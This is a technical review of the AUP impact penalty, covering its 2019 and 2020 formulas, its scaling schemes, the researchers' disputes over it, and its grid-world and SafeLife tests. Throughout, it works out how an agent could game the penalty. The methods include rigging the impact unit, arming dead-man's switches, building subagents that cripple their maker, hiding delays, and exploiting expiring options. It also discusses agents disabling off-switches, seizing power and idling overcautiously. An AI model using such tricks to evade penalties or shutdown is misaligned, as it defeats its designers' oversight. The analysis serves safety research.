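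In one of his examples, an agent stands next to a paint bucket and a closet with a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. The unit is 0.5 and N is 1. The task is to paint the square, which the agent can do by knocking over the bucket. This earns a reward of 1 but rules out one of the four goals, for a raw penalty of 0.25 and a scaled penalty of 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet rules out two goals and earns no reward, for a score of −1, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

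Penalties also accumulate. Suppose pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.5, but the reward never arrives. An agent that looked only at future penalties could keep pressing forever. Turner therefore adds the penalties for past actions to any plan that involves acting, until the end of a long period called an epoch (he suggests 100 years).

### Rigging the machine

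With N = 10 and a unit of 0.01, the budget is 0.1. An action with a raw penalty of 0.3 has a scaled penalty of 3, so the agent won't take it. But suppose the agent first rewires the paperclip machine so that the signal also drains a large battery, which raises the unit to 0.05. The budget is now 0.5, and the same action has a scaled penalty of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The agent will take the action if the reward is more than 0.6.

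The rewiring incurs almost no penalty, for the same reason that arming a dead-man's switch incurs almost none. An agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would not send the signal, so its attainable values don't change. An inaction rollout would set off a device that responds to no-ops, but it doesn't help here because the rewired machine responds only to the paperclip signal.

Turner's direct answer is to give a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. The penalty for the rewiring is then larger than anything the agent could gain from the task. A commenter on the post expected the rule to forbid about half of all actions, presumably because most actions shift the unit slightly up or down. Turner called this "a great point". The designers could ignore rises of less than 1%, but then the agent could raise the unit from 0.01 to 0.05 in a little over 160 steps. The rule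 also doesn't cover a rise that the agent didn't cause, such as when the owner installs a bigger machine.

The designers could also measure 50 similar small actions and use the lowest nonzero impact as the unit. An agent that rigs 49 machines then gains nothing as long as the fiftieth still gives 0.01. But similar machines may well share a power supply, so a single change could raise all 50 measurements. The agent could also exploit the exclusion of zeros. Suppose one machine gives 0.01 and the rest give 0.05. If the agent cuts the cable to the first machine, sending it a signal has exactly the same effect as a no-op. That measurement becomes zero and is excluded, so the unit rises to 0.05.

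A stronger safeguard is to set the unit to the lowest non-zero value the agent has ever calculated. The unit can then never rise, so the rewired machine and the cut cable have no effect once the agent has recorded 0.01. This seems to make the penalty for raising the unit unnecessary, and dropping that penalty would also remove its false alarms. The first measurement has to come before the agent can touch the machines, and the record has to survive restarts.

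The drawback is that a single unusually low reading permanently lowers the budget. An agent that is switched off has an attainable value of 0 for every goal. If it briefly believes that it's 99% likely to be switched off at once whatever it does, the paperclip matters only in the remaining 1% of cases, and the unit falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The budget then stays at 0.001, even though the belief may turn out to be wrong a minute later. Taking the minimum across 50 actions also makes low readings more likely. The same commenter thought this would often leave the agent unable to do anything. Turner agreed that designers would probably want to avoid that, and said he had concentrated on ruling out bad actions.

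If the unit is exactly zero, every action except the no-op receives a penalty of 1.01. Turner suggests having the agent announce that this has happened so that people can take it offline. The rule also addresses an attack from the discussion, in which an agent that expects to be shut down in 100 steps seizes control and sets an irreversible timer to shut itself down at step 100. Any comparison made after that step shows no difference, because the agent is switched off in both cases. But if the agent is certain it will be shut down, the delayed value of the paperclip is also zero, and the rule would force the agent to do nothing. If it has even a 0.1% chance of survival, the value isn't zero, and preventing the attack depends on the ordinary penalty.

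### Dividing by almost nothing

A unit of exactly zero adds 1.01 to the penalty for each action. A unit of one billionth is far harsher. With N = 10, it turns an action's raw penalty of 0.001 into 100,000. Arbital describes an impact penalty that someone once wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction, X/Y, whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected to the denominator. An agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even tinier.

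Suppose an agent has committed itself to an action with a raw penalty of 0.005. At the usual unit of 0.01, the scaled penalty is 0.05. If the unit has dropped to a millionth by the time the agent acts, the scaled penalty is 500, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of this adds 0.5 to the expected penalty. A one-in-a-million chance that the unit is a trillionth adds 500. The less likely case adds more because the penalty grows faster than the probability shrinks. Arbital adds that an agent might think of such cases only once it had become more intelligent than people, so its behaviour in training would give no warning.

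Turner accepted that small denominators are generally bad in a utility function, but thought this one was fine because he expected the unit to vary along with the impacts it scales. If some change makes everything the agent does a thousand times less consequential, the unit shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. He also pointed out that the agent's score stays bounded as long as it can choose to do nothing later. In the example, an agent that hasn't committed itself can wait to see whether the unit has dropped, and pause if it has. It then loses at most the task score, which can't exceed 1, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a drop lowers its expected score by at most 0.001.

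This reply covers an agent with no other concern, but not a unit that falls by itself because someone has damaged the machine or the agent has misjudged the paperclip. If the agent then pauses, it avoids a huge penalty but leaves the task undone. The agent also has a reason to guard the machine against wear. If there is an even chance that wear will make a job worth 0.6 impossible, preventing the wear is worth 0.3. It's unclear whether guarding the machine would count as raising the unit, since it would leave the unit higher than pausing would, but no higher than it is now.

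### When the agent grows richer

Under the 2019 formula, an agent's growth enlarges the divisor and weakens the penalty. With a paperclip as the unit, growth may instead shrink the divisor and strengthen the penalty, since a paperclip's worth of energy matters less to an agent that has plenty. Turner says the penalties for an agent with a solar system's worth of computing material should stay roughly the same, because the agent keeps recalculating the unit. The agent might still make several times as many paperclips by using the same budget more efficiently.

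Whether the budget shrinks depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose that an agent with energy E has an attainable value of E/(E + 100) for every goal, and that making a paperclip takes one unit of energy. N is again 10.

| Energy | Attainable value | Impact unit | Penalty for spending 5 energy | Penalty for a change of 0.1 in attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.51 | 4 |
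| 900 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 10,000 |

Turner's claim holds for small uses of energy, which incur about the same penalty however much energy the agent has. But for anything that changes attainable value by a fixed amount, such as breaking an object the agent can't replace, the penalty climbs steeply as the agent gains energy. If attainable value rose linearly with energy, the unit wouldn't fall at all.

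The falling unit also helps with the problem near the ceiling. Dividing by Q(s,∅) penalized a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 more than one from 0.9 to 0.99, although Turner thought the second was more dangerous. In the table's world, the paperclip scale gives the first rise a penalty of 16 and the second a penalty of 90, which is the order he wanted.

This causes problems for two of the safeguards. Spending energy makes the agent poorer, which raises the unit very slightly, so a strict charge for raising the unit would forbid the agent to spend anything. If the penalty uses the lowest unit ever recorded, an agent whose energy grew to 9,900 and then fell back to 100 would keep the smallest unit and incur a penalty of about 1,300 for spending 5. Turner also considers an extreme case, an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. It can undo anything, so the paperclip has no impact,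 the unit is zero and the agent does nothing. He calls this result trivial and unrepresentative.

### Catching self-improvement

Turner's conjecture that AUP steeply penalizes general self-improvement relies on the immediate comparison. An agent could install a faster processor, use it and remove it before the delayed comparison. But if attainable values cover a period at least as long as the epoch, the immediate comparison includes the steps when the processor is in use, for every auxiliary goal.

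With N = 10 and a unit of 0.01, an upgrade that raises the average attainable value from 0.5 to 0.7 has a penalty of 0.2/(10 × 0.01) = 2, so the agent won't install it. Splitting the upgrade into ten smaller ones, each with a penalty of 0.2, would give the same total, whereas under the 2019 formula splitting lowered the total. Turner expects the agent to make only the narrow improvements that its task requires.

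The argument is weaker for an upgrade that the agent could just as well install after a pause, because the baseline then already includes the upgrade, one step late. Suppose the auxiliary goals run for 1,000 steps and each step of delay reduces attainable value by 0.001. Each step of installation has a scaled penalty of only 0.01, so a 20-step upgrade has a total penalty of 0.2. Turner answered a similar worry about seizing control by saying that "time is utility", and that one extra step of effective action is not trivial compared with making a paperclip. The penalty therefore depends heavily on how small the paperclip's impact is. With a unit of 0.00005, the same delay would have a penalty of 2 per step, and the agent would not install the upgrade.

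The helper that finishes on time or one turn late was based on an idea from the commenter Ofer, who also found a way to hide the delay. The agent has a 100-step plan to seize control, and first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses during the plan. It then succeeds at step 101 whether or not it pauses, so every action in the plan leaves the same attainable value as a pause. Turner agreed that this avoids the immediate penalty, but said it would still incur the delayed one. Ofer then proposed a second device that undoes the agent's work if the agent begins a long series of no-ops, so that the delayed comparison shows no difference either. Turner doubted that anything could reverse so much without using resources and having an impact of its own. His main reply was that intent verification would forbid building either device.

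### Testing an action's purpose

Intent verification relies on the fact that an agent working toward a goal has no reason to do something that helps less than doing nothing. An agent that cares only about the task would not build a device to delay its own plan, because the device is useful only for lowering the penalty.

Write Q_T(s,a) for the best task score the agent could expect by the end of the epoch if it took action a and then pursued the task as well as possible, *without* any impact penalty. The rule adds a charge to the ordinary penalty:

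$$\text{charge}(s,a)=\begin{cases}1.01 & \text{if } a\neq\varnothing \text{ and } Q_T(s,a)\le Q_T(s,\varnothing)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One of several tricks Turner had in mind is "ex ante offsetting", in which the agent sets events in motion early, for example by arming a dead-man's switch, so that a later action has a smaller penalty. Another is a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows the agent whatever observations keep that goal's attainable value unchanged.

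The figures below show the rule applied to several actions in the vase room, where each step of delay still multiplies the delivery's value by 0.9.

| Situation | Action | Q_T after the action | Q_T after a pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | Barge past the shelf | 1 | 0.9 | Allowed |
| No device | Arm the device | 0.9 | 0.9 | Charged |
| No device | Take the first step of the detour | 0.81 | 0.9 | Charged |
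| No device, shelf one step away | Step toward the shelf while arming the device | 0.9 | 0.81 | Allowed |
| Live device that would break vases | Unhook the weight | 0.9 | 0.9 | Charged |
| Live device that would also crush the box | Build a second device | 0.9 | 0 | Allowed |

The rule penalizes arming the device when arming is a separate step. The robot could deliver the box just as soon if it paused instead, so arming doesn't help the delivery, and the penalty of 1.01 is more than the delivery is worth.

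The test misses arming when the robot combines it with something useful. Suppose the robot loops the trigger's cord round the box, so that carrying the box toward the shelf also pulls the weight into place. Carrying the box brings the delivery closer, so the robot incurs no penalty. Turner proposes dividing time into steps short enough that each trick includes at least one step that doesn't help the task. That would catch a robot that stops to tie the cord, but not one that carries the box and sets the weight in a single movement.

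For agents with coarse actions, such as "go to the store and buy food", Turner suggests a stricter version. The agent may choose only between the no-op and what a pure task-maximizer would do, and it follows the maximizer's plan until the impact becomes too high. But if pulling the cord takes no extra time, carrying the box with the cord attached is as good for the task as carrying it without, so the stricter version allows both.

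The rule also compares each action with a no-op, so it has the same weakness as the baseline it is supposed to protect. Suppose the falling weight would crush the box as well as the vases. Once the device is live, pausing ruins the task and leaves a Q_T of 0, so almost any other action is better than pausing, including building more devices. This can happen even if the robot didn't plan it. The same problem arises in a moving car, where nearly anything the driver does serves the journey better than letting go of the wheel, so the rule has little effect until the car stops.

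A helper that is good at the task also passes. Turner says that an agent with a chauffeur's job could build a self-driving car that takes a single action to start, and that at least the weaker form of intent verification should allow this. He considers this a useful way to get work done within the rules. But it means the rule doesn't distinguish a helper built only for the task from one also built to hide its maker's impact.

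### Could such an agent do anything useful?

The detour is the more awkward entry in the table because the rule forbids it, even though it breaks no vases and is exactly what an impact penalty should encourage. Q_T is calculated as if the robot will go back to maximizing the task without restraint. Under that assumption, Q_T is higher for pausing a step and then barging through the vases than for taking the detour.

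Ofer raised this problem for far more capable agents. If the best way to make paperclips is to seize control first, then an agent that takes the first of five ordinary steps toward one paperclip has wasted its time, because in the imagined future it abandons the paperclip and seizes control. Only the fifth step, which completes the paperclip, could pass. Another commenter argued that any cautious plan contains steps that set the task back. A coffee-making robot that takes care not to crush a baby makes its coffee a little later. At a fine enough scale, genuine caution would fail the test as well as tricks.

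Turner replied that many imperfect actions are still better than doing nothing. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and a robot that crushes a baby is likely to be shut off. He accepted that there would be false alarms, but thought that stopping the malicious tricks was harder, and that designers could make the rule more lenient once they had done so. Ofer answered that one could say the same of a filter that rejects actions at random, and that Turner had to show the rule could let good actions through while still stopping bad ones. Turner called the comparison a strawman, and listed the tuning of the rule among his open questions. That seems a fair description of the work so far, but the detour suggests that leniency alone won't be enough. Arming the device leaves a Q_T of 0.9 and the detour leaves 0.81, so any threshold loose enough to admit the detour also admits the device.

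A commenter also asked whether the agent would wait until the last moment. If the task only requires the box to arrive by the end of the epoch, and the agent is certain that it can deliver the box later, then no action beats waiting until time has almost run out. Turner thought this might happen when waiting was harmless, and didn't consider it a problem. If the agent was wrong, it would start acting when it realized.

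The commenter who objected to the charge for raising the unit also argued that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure, so he should add the requirement that the agent can do something. The commenter doubted that any measure could be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. One worry was that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Turner calculates the unit from the immediate comparison, so it doesn't include such long-term effects. If the attainable values average 0.5 and each action raises the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point, each action adds 0.005 to the raw penalty, and twenty of them would use up a budget of 0.1.

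Turner had noticed this effect and was partly pleased with it, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid whatever people would disapprove of. He admitted that it could be too restrictive, but said he had worked on the method for two months and had hardly tried to relax it. The post says "I do not claim that AUP is presently AGI-safe" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). It also leaves open whether some bad behaviour would both suit an ordinary task-maximizer and escape the impact penalty. Intent verification would let any such behaviour through.

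He also argued that people had named particular methods that AUP rules out, but not yet a goal that an AUP agent could not pursue in some low-impact way. Delivering the box in the vase room seems to be such a goal under the strict form of intent verification. The robot can deliver the box without breaking anything, but the rule gives a penalty of 1.01 for the first step of the only route that does so.

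## Dividing by what inaction costs

The paperclip scale needed a machine to measure and several extra rules to protect it. In 2020 Turner went back to the shorter 2019 formula and revised it for a very capable agent. He wanted a scale that would still make sense as the agent gained power, and a formula simple enough for people to understand all its incentives.

### Four changes to the formula

Turner starts from AUP with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains switched on. Collecting resources and avoiding deactivation both raise the attainable value for this goal, so that value seems a good measure of power. But a superintelligent agent could build a machine that, like Armstrong's subagent, keeps the value constant however much power the agent gains over people.

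His first change is to drop the auxiliary goals and measure the agent's ability to do its own task. From here on, Q(s,a) is the most task reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|}{Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

Turner's reason is his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them involves seeking power. An agent seeks power to do better at its own goal, so it has no reason to seek power if the penalty outweighs the benefit of doing better. When the penalty measures the agent's ability to do its task, the agent can't get better at the task without changing that measurement, as it could if the penalty measured its ability to survive.

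The agent maximizes its task reward minus the penalty, so one might object that the combined score it can attain could rise sharply while its measured ability stayed flat. Turner answers that the combined score can't exceed the task reward, since the penalty only subtracts from it. If the attainable task reward stays at 0.6, the combined score can be at most 0.6. He notes that this score could still rise toward that limit, say from 0.2 to 0.6, but he doesn't see this as a big problem.

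The second change is to leave out immediate reward. Suppose the robot in the vase room has carried its box to the destination and only has to put it down, for a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9, putting it down now is worth 1 and pausing first is worth 0.9, so the penalty is 0.11λ, even though the robot gains no new ability. Turner therefore compares only what the agent could still earn afterwards. Write V*(s) for the most task reward the agent could collect from state s, s′ for the state after the action and s″ for the state after a no-op:

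$$\lambda\,\frac{|V^*(s')-V^*(s'')|}{Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

(If chance affects what happens next, the formula uses the average over the possible states.)

The third change replaces the divisor with V*(s) − Q(s,∅), the task reward that the agent gives up by pausing for one step. If this is zero because no action is better than pausing, the agent does nothing.

The fourth change is to penalize only gains. A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to earn reward than the best plan would, and Turner doesn't want to discourage caution. The finished penalty is

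$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(V^*(s')-V^*(s''),\,0\bigr)}{V^*(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

The figures below show how the four changes affect two harmless actions. In one, the robot puts the box down at its destination. In the other, it carries the box the last step before putting it down.

| Version of the penalty | Putting the box down | Carrying it one step closer |
|---|---|---|
| Own task as the goal | 0.11λ | 0.11λ |
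| Immediate reward left out | 1.11λ | 0.12λ |
| New divisor | 10λ | 1.11λ |
| Only gains count | 0 | 1.11λ |

The second and third changes make the penalty for delivering the box much larger, because the delivery uses up the only reward and the formula still penalizes losses. The fourth change removes that penalty, but the robot now incurs a penalty of more than λ for taking one step with a box. When the best available step earns no immediate reward, V*(s) equals γV*(s′). Since Q(s,∅) equals γV*(s″), the divisor is γ times the numerator, and the penalty is λ/γ however small the gain.

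Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that leaving out immediate reward is safe only if an agent that maximizes only its reward for the current step would be safe. If the robot can earn its whole reward with one destructive action, the robot incurs no penalty for that action.

### Why the penalty no longer fades

Suppose V*(s) is 1. The agent could earn 0.5 after idling for a step, 0.6 after a mild action, and 1.0 after seizing power. None of these actions gives an immediate reward, and we ignore discounting. The penalty for seizing power is λ × (1.0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = λ, and for the mild action it is λ × (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2λ.

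The penalty is therefore the fraction of the gap between idling and the best action that the agent closes. Suppose the agent becomes so capable that Q(s,∅), its value from idling, is 0.99. Seizing power would then raise that value by only 0.01, and dividing by Q(s,∅) would give a penalty of about 0.01λ. The new divisor is the gap itself, which is also 0.01, so the penalty is still λ. It therefore still applies to the small gains near the ceiling that Turner thought were especially dangerous.

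The new divisor also covers gains that look small because they can wait. If the designers plan to shut the agent down in five minutes, the agent has almost the same prospects whether it prevents this now or a step later, so the 2019 formula without rollouts gives almost no penalty. The new divisor shrinks with the difference, so the penalty is large if preventing the shutdown is part of the agent's best plan.

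Adding a constant to the task reward no longer changes the penalty, because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying the reward by 100 also leaves the fraction unchanged but makes λ small compared with the task reward, so designers still have to match λ to the size of the reward.

### Rigging the new formula

Turner has said that the other three changes follow directly from the idea behind AUP. He arrived at the divisor by asking what rescaling would make sense in many situations and that an agent couldn't game to shrink the penalty.

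A dead-man's switch that makes idling worth 0 raises the penalty for the mild action to λ × 0.6 / 1 = 0.6λ. The penalty for seizing power stays at λ × 1 / 1 = λ. It used to be five times as large as the penalty for the mild action and is now less than twice as large, so the impact penalty distinguishes the two actions less well.

Turner's method of gradually relaxing λ depends on that margin, and he again suggests a ratio of at least ten. In this example, an action that leaves 0.55 would just meet that condition without the device, but only actions that leave 0.1 or less would meet it with the device.

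The agent has no reason to build the device, though. Arming it would incur no penalty, because the agent could still earn 1.0 afterwards. But the device would raise the penalty for most later actions and lower it for none. The danger comes from hazards that already exist, such as a moving car that will crash if the driver does nothing. Removing such a hazard can also incur a penalty, since it improves on idling, but the penalty can't be much larger than λ. In the rigged vase room, unhooking the weight incurred a penalty of 4 under the 2019 formula, with λ at 1.

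An agent would have to make idling *better* to lower its penalty. If it built a device that raised the value of idling from 0.5 to 0.6, the mild action would incur no penalty. Building the device would also incur no penalty, provided it didn't raise the best the agent could do. Seizing power would still incur a penalty of λ, since it would still close the whole remaining gap.

Armstrong's helper that finishes on time or one turn late exploits the same comparison by making construction and pausing equally good for the task. Turner at first thought that using the agent's own goal would stop a helper from neutralizing the penalty, because the helper would have to hold down the agent's ability to do its task. Armstrong replied that the helper only needs to cripple its maker, so that all the maker's actions are equivalent, and can then pursue the task itself. The divisor is then zero, so under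 the formula the maker does nothing, and it doesn't need to act because the helper is pursuing the task. Turner accepted that the problem had survived all his other improvements and that this was some evidence, though not strong evidence, of its difficulty.

The agent can also lower its penalty by enlarging the divisor, which is the gap in value between idling and the best available action. Suppose idling is worth 0.5 and the best action, seizing a factory, is worth 0.7. The penalty for seizing the factory is then λ × 0.2 / 0.2 = λ. If the agent also has an option worth 1.0 that expires after this step, the divisor grows to 0.5 and the penalty falls to λ × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4λ. The agent never has to use the option, but the option has to expire, because if it were still available after a pause, idling would be worth 1.0 as well.

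Creating the option incurs a large penalty. Suppose the agent can build it only at the previous step. Building leaves 1.0 and pausing leaves 0.7, so the penalty is λ × 0.3 / 0.3 = λ. Building the option and then seizing the factory incurs a total of 1.4λ, compared with λ for seizing the factory alone. Under the 2019 formula, an agent could reduce the penalty for growth by splitting it into small steps. Here each step of the best available plan adds about λ, so longer construction increases the total.

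But the agent may not have to create anything. If a valuable opportunity arises by itself and is about to pass, the agent can wait for that moment to seize the factory and incur a penalty of only 0.4λ. A commenter on Turner's proposal warned that the formula would encourage an agent to concentrate the power of its actions into particular steps. For example, it might give up its chance of settling other galaxies so that taking over our own incurs a smaller penalty.

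Turner replied that it depends on whether there is a large enough buffer between reasonable plans and catastrophes, and he thought there was. Designers can limit the reward to between 0 and 1, and he generally expected some reasonable plan to earn at least 20% or so of the maximum. The limit helps in the factory example because no option can be worth more than 1.0, so the penalty can't fall below 0.4λ. It helps less if the agent starts with little. If idling leaves 0.01 and seizing the factory leaves 0.1, an expiring option worth 1.0 lowers the penalty from λ to 0.09λ. Turner said he didn't know what would happen if reasonable plans had a very low expected reward.

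In a later interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner said he had become less excited about using impact penalties to make very capable systems safe. He compared the permitted impact to a knob. Even if the knob worked, competing firms, each deciding independently, would face pressure to turn it up a little further, and he expected someone to turn it too far. A smaller margin between mild and extreme actions would leave less room for such mistakes.

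### An off-switch in a grid world

Turner tested the new formula in Correction, the small grid world in which an agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Under the 2019 formula without rollouts, the only substantial penalty it incurs is λ for finishing the level, so it disables the switch for any λ up to 1. Under the new formula, it does so only when λ is 0.125 or less.

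The agent now incurs a penalty for each step of the best route to the goal, but not for reaching it. A threshold of 0.125 would fit a route with about eight such steps, each incurring a penalty of about λ, since eight penalties of 0.125 add up to the reward of 1.

This is a clear improvement over the version Turner compared it with, but the same calculation applies to a level without an off-switch. If an agent had to walk eight steps down an empty corridor before collecting its reward, it would refuse for any λ much above 0.125. The Correction result therefore doesn't show whether the agent avoids gaining power or just avoids long tasks. In this grid world, an agent using the older AUP with rollouts already left the switch alone when the penalty compared its prospects after several steps of waiting.

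### The dispute over the agent's own reward

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that the penalty for long tasks is a general feature of the formula. He considered a deterministic world in which the task reward depends only on the state and some action is always better than pausing. Each step of the best plan then incurs a penalty of λ/γ. He concluded that these penalties add up without limit, so the agent can never permanently adopt the best plan, whatever the task.

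His sum discounts the task rewards but not the penalties. Discounting both makes the total penalty finite, but the problem remains. With γ at 0.9, the discounted penalties for following the best plan forever total λ / (0.9 × 0.1), or about 11.1λ. If the task gives a reward of at most 1 per step, the discounted rewards total at most 10. An agent with λ above 0.9 would therefore idle rather than follow the best plan, even if that plan were only to water plants.

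Shah then replaced the divisor with a constant, to check whether the strange result came from the scaling. He assumed that pausing leaves the world exactly as it is and that the agent never takes an action worse than pausing. Most of the penalties then cancel from one step to the next, and the agent in effect maximizes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl[R(s_t)-k\,V^*(s_t)\bigr]$$

where k is a positive constant proportional to λ. The agent loses reward for being in a good state, in direct proportion to how good the state is for its task. Shah thought this had more in common with satisficing (settling for a good enough result) or quantilization (choosing at random from among the better actions) than with measuring power. He would rather use one of those methods, since they are simpler.

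Krakovna made the related objection that the new penalty sets the task reward directly against itself, so depending on λ the agent would probably either do nothing or just maximize its reward. The earlier example with three actions illustrates this if we assume that the agent later collects the full value of whichever action it chooses, with no further penalties.

| λ | Idling | Mild action | Seizing power |
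|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The mild action is never the single best choice. Its advantage over idling and its penalty are both a fifth as large as those of seizing power, so any λ that deters the agent from seizing power also deters it from the mild action.

Immediate rewards incur no penalty, which partly solves the problem but favours short jobs over long ones. A commenter compared an action that gives a reward of 1 every time with a series of actions that gives a larger reward at the end. Suppose the series takes five steps and gives 10. Ignoring discounting, repeating the small job yields 5 over the same period, while the long job yields 10 minus a penalty of about 4λ for its four preparatory steps. If λ is above 1.25, the agent keeps repeating the small job, even if the long job is harmless and requires few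 resources. Turner said he was sympathetic to arguments that this variant wasn't quite right.

Shah also doubted that one could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. He argued that optimizing over time means doing things now that make later success more likely, so ruling those out would leave only actions with immediate rewards. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he expands production capacity or upgrades the machines. Turner said the manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or reduce defects by buying different steel. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and still thought there was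 a natural concept here, but he didn't define it.

Shah thought that removing the auxiliary goals gave up most of AUP's benefit. An agent that follows the best plan for its own task in a predictable world never has a surprise that changes its expected reward. But it isn't pursuing the auxiliary goals, so its attainable values for them can change even if it predicts everything perfectly. This makes those values a good proxy for power in most circumstances. The auxiliary goals can be gamed, as subagents show, but Shah expected this to matter only in very strange situations or when an agent was searching hard for loopholes.

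Researchers also disagreed about whose abilities the penalty protects. Krakovna argued that random auxiliary goals cover many of the outcomes people might care about, whereas the agent's own reward is usually a poor guide to what people want. If it were a good guide, nobody would need an impact penalty. On AXRP, Turner argued that preserving an agent's abilities might help people, because their losses are limited if they can still correct the agent and it can still do the right thing. But that argument concerns the agent's ability to pursue the *right* goal, and the 2020 formula measures only its ability to pursue the goal it already has.

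The vase room shows how little protection this gives against side effects. If the robot barges past the shelf, it collects its reward of 1 immediately and incurs no penalty, because broken vases don't affect its ability to deliver boxes. If it takes the detour, its second step improves on pausing and incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, or λ when discounted to the start. The detour is worth 0.81 − λ, so the penalty gives the robot an extra reason to break the vases.

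Krakovna's example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI doesn't become any better at designing viruses. The formula therefore wouldn't penalize it for causing the pandemic, though it would penalize it for reading biology textbooks. She doubted that dangerous systems would do most of their harm by seeking power, since pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world.

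Turner replied that he had designed the formula for superintelligent agents, whose main danger he thought might be power-seeking. An agent that people can still control would avoid breaking vases because it would get into trouble. He agreed that methods based on the agent's own reward were "wildly inappropriate" for ordinary side-effect problems.

A test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) supports him on that last point. The paper applies AUP in SafeLife, a set of large grid worlds where agents can easily disturb living patterns that their reward doesn't cover. When the researchers used the task reward as the auxiliary goal, the agent caused about as many side effects as one trained without a penalty, because changes in its ability to do the task didn't correlate with side effects. The paper's formula penalizes losses as well as gains and has a constant scale, so this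 tested only Turner's first change, not the finished formula.

Krakovna said in the same discussion that the finished formula had no experimental validation. Turner objected that it would be fairer to say nobody had validated it thoroughly. As far as she could tell, he had tested it only in Correction. She proposed a grid world in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. The formula would pass if some value of λ led the agent to choose the first option. Her objection would be correct if the agent switched straight from taking over the world to doing nothing as λ increased.

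## What has been tested and proved

Most experiments on AUP test whether the penalty prevents side effects. The agent had few ways to rig the penalty's baseline or enlarge its scale in the test worlds, so even good results are weak evidence that the penalty is hard to game.

### Five small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the 2019 formula in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In Options, the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to the goal. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing person. In Correction, it can disable its off-switch. In Interference, it can stop a pallet from reaching someone. In Offset, the agent earns its reward by getting a vase off a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back.

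The task reward was 1. If the agent caused the side effect, the researchers recorded a penalty of 2 that the agent never saw. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary goals, a λ of 0.67 and the sum of the values Q(s,∅) as the scale. One AUP agent learned by trial and error without a model, while the other agents with an impact penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time.

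| Agent | Baseline | What the penalty counts | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP without a model | Stepwise inaction, one step only | Gains and losses | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | Starting state | Gains and losses | Correction, Interference |
| Fixed-baseline AUP | Fixed inaction | Gains and losses | Offset |
| Losses-only AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Correction |
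| Relative reachability | Fixed inaction | Losses | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | – | – | Options, Damage, Correction |

In Offset, the test that came closest to showing an agent gaming its penalty, both agents with a fixed baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their experiments when the penalty for taking the vase off the belt was above zero. These agents changed the world to match the baseline but couldn't change the baseline itself.

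None of the agents could build a device or a helper, because they could only move in four directions or do nothing, and they affected objects by touching them. They also had little room to become more capable. The main exception was Correction, where disabling the switch changes what a later pause leads to and keeps the attainable values from falling to zero.

The missing materials matter because the planners would probably have used them. A planner with a perfect model searches for the highest-scoring sequence of actions, so it should find any trick that raises its score and fits within nine steps.

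The simulations in this test all ended at time step 9, regardless of when the agent acted. This helps because the device with a clock relies on each new simulation reaching one step further than the last. A device that goes live after step 9 doesn't affect any of the simulations, so it can't lower the penalty for barging. But actions taken late get only a short simulation.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested agents in SafeLife, which extends Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a cell next to it. It earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Changes to the green patterns nearby did not affect its reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with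 how they would have developed without the agent.

This version of AUP used a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They trained a second network to estimate attainable values for this goal and kept that network fixed while the agent learned its task. The formula averages the penalty over the auxiliary goals and doesn't divide by Q(s,∅).

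The figures below compare AUP with the same training method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

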